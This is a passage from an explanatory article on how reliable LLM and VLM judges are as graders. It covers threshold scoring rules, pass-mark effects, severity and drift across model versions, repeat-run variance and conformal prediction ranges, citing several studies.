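The rule creates a steep jump at 25. The same sentence would get a total of 24 if its meaning score were 24, but 66 if it were 25. In Korobeynikova and colleagues' test on 360 simplifications, the judges' totals had a correlation of 0.72 with human totals, but in one distinct group the judges gave 40 to 100 and people gave less than 20. The jump may explain part of this result. If people score the meaning at 20 and the judges score it at 30, that 10-point disagreement on one criterion becomes 48 points in the total. They didn't compare the rule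 with a plain weighted average, so its effect on agreement is unknown.

On a scale with five fixed values, a rule that applies only below 25 covers only the bottom band. In *DETECT*, a meaning score of 25 describes a sentence that "loses basic meaning", but with full marks for simplicity and fluency that sentence would still total 70. A team using five bands would probably want the rule to apply at 25 as well.

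### Why a pass mark makes one boundary decisive

A pass mark of 0.75 in effect revalues the five bands as 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The pass rate no longer depends on equal spacing between bands, but only on which side of the boundary between 0.50 and 0.75 the judge places each response. Confusing 0 with 0.50 changes no decisions, while grading a 0.75 response as 0.50 turns a pass into a fail.

The number of wrong pass/fail decisions depends on how close the answers' correct grades are to the pass mark. Suppose that 0.75 passes and 0.50 fails, and that a judge grades 10% of answers one band too high and 10% one band too low. If half of the answers belong at 0.50 and half at 0.75, the judge makes the wrong decision on 10% of them. If half belong at 0 and half at 1.00, errors of one band never change a decision.

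*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect with yes/no criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten elements and got only 4.72% of its verdicts on individual elements wrong. Its pass/fail decisions were wrong for 3.9% of answers when the pass mark was 4 out of 10, but for 10% when the pass mark was 6, which is close to the average true score of 5.45. The judge passed too many answers because it marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present and only 0.1% of the present elements as missing.

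In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores for Brazilian exam essays (0.47 to 0.56), but they differed in severity, with average grades up to 219 points apart out of 1,000. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on the grade from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-graded essays cut these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

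Such a correction can also go out of date when the model is updated. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points on the same essays, which would look like a sudden decline in the students' writing. Regrading the same 20 essays after each update would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

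A judge may also grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges graded each response ten times, and at least 20% of grades differed from the judge's most frequent grade for that response. A team can reserve repeat grading for answers in the two bands beside the pass mark. If the judge passes an answer in 80% of runs, a majority vote of five runs cuts the chance of a fail from 20% to 6%. At 60%, the chance falls only from 40% to 32%, so a person should probably decide the closest cases.

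### How uncertain a single grade is

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, compared individual grades from vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images as well as text, with human scores. LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 5,717 answers to questions about images, using a prompt that described each level from 1 to 5. Their grades matched the human score exactly in 32 to 34% of cases and differed by two or more points in 24 to 30%.

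The researchers turned each grade into a range with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how wide a range has to be. In its simplest form, if 90% of predictions on a set of human-graded answers are within 1.5 points of the human score, a new prediction of 3.5 gets a range of 2 to 5. In their main version, they used half of the answers to train a small network to predict the human score from the probabilities that the judge assigned to the scores 1 to 5, and to set a cut-off so that the ranges would include the human score 90% of the time. They tested the ranges on the other half and repeated the procedure with ten random splits.

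The widest possible range on this scale is 4 points. The average range was 2.85 points wide for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4. A width of 3.05 points is about three steps between bands, or 0.76 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. Most ranges this wide include any pass mark near the middle of the scale.

According to the published error tables, with a pass mark of 4 the judges would make the same decision as the human grader for roughly 63 to 68% of answers, while passing every answer would match the human decision for 54%. The ranges are less reliable for the worst answers. LLaVA-Critic's ranges contained the human score for 90% of answers overall, but for only 53% of those that people had graded 1, because it tends to overrate bad answers.

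The width of the ranges varied by task. LLaVA-Critic's ranges averaged 2.08 points for questions about the aesthetic quality of images and 3.50 for infographics. Scores for chart questions had the highest correlation with human scores of all 14 categories, 0.51, yet their ranges still averaged 3.08 points. Kumar and colleagues' title describes this pattern as ranking without scoring, but that overstates the quality of the ranking, since correlations over the whole set were only 0.30 to 0.46.

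Part of the width comes from the human scores. Only one person scored each answer, and if another person would have scored it differently, even an excellent judge would need a wide range. On a second benchmark of 8,726 image captions, where scores from several people were averaged, LLaVA-Critic's average range was only 0.68 points. The researchers conclude that the task and the quality of the human scores matter more than the judge. But Phi-4's average range was 3.60 points on a sample of the same captions, so a narrow range also requires a suitable judge.

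Ranges like these can help identify which answers a person needs to check. An answer passes if its whole range is above the pass mark and fails if its whole range is below. A human grades the rest. With LLaVA-Critic, this method could settle many of the captions, but most of the chart answers would need a human grader.
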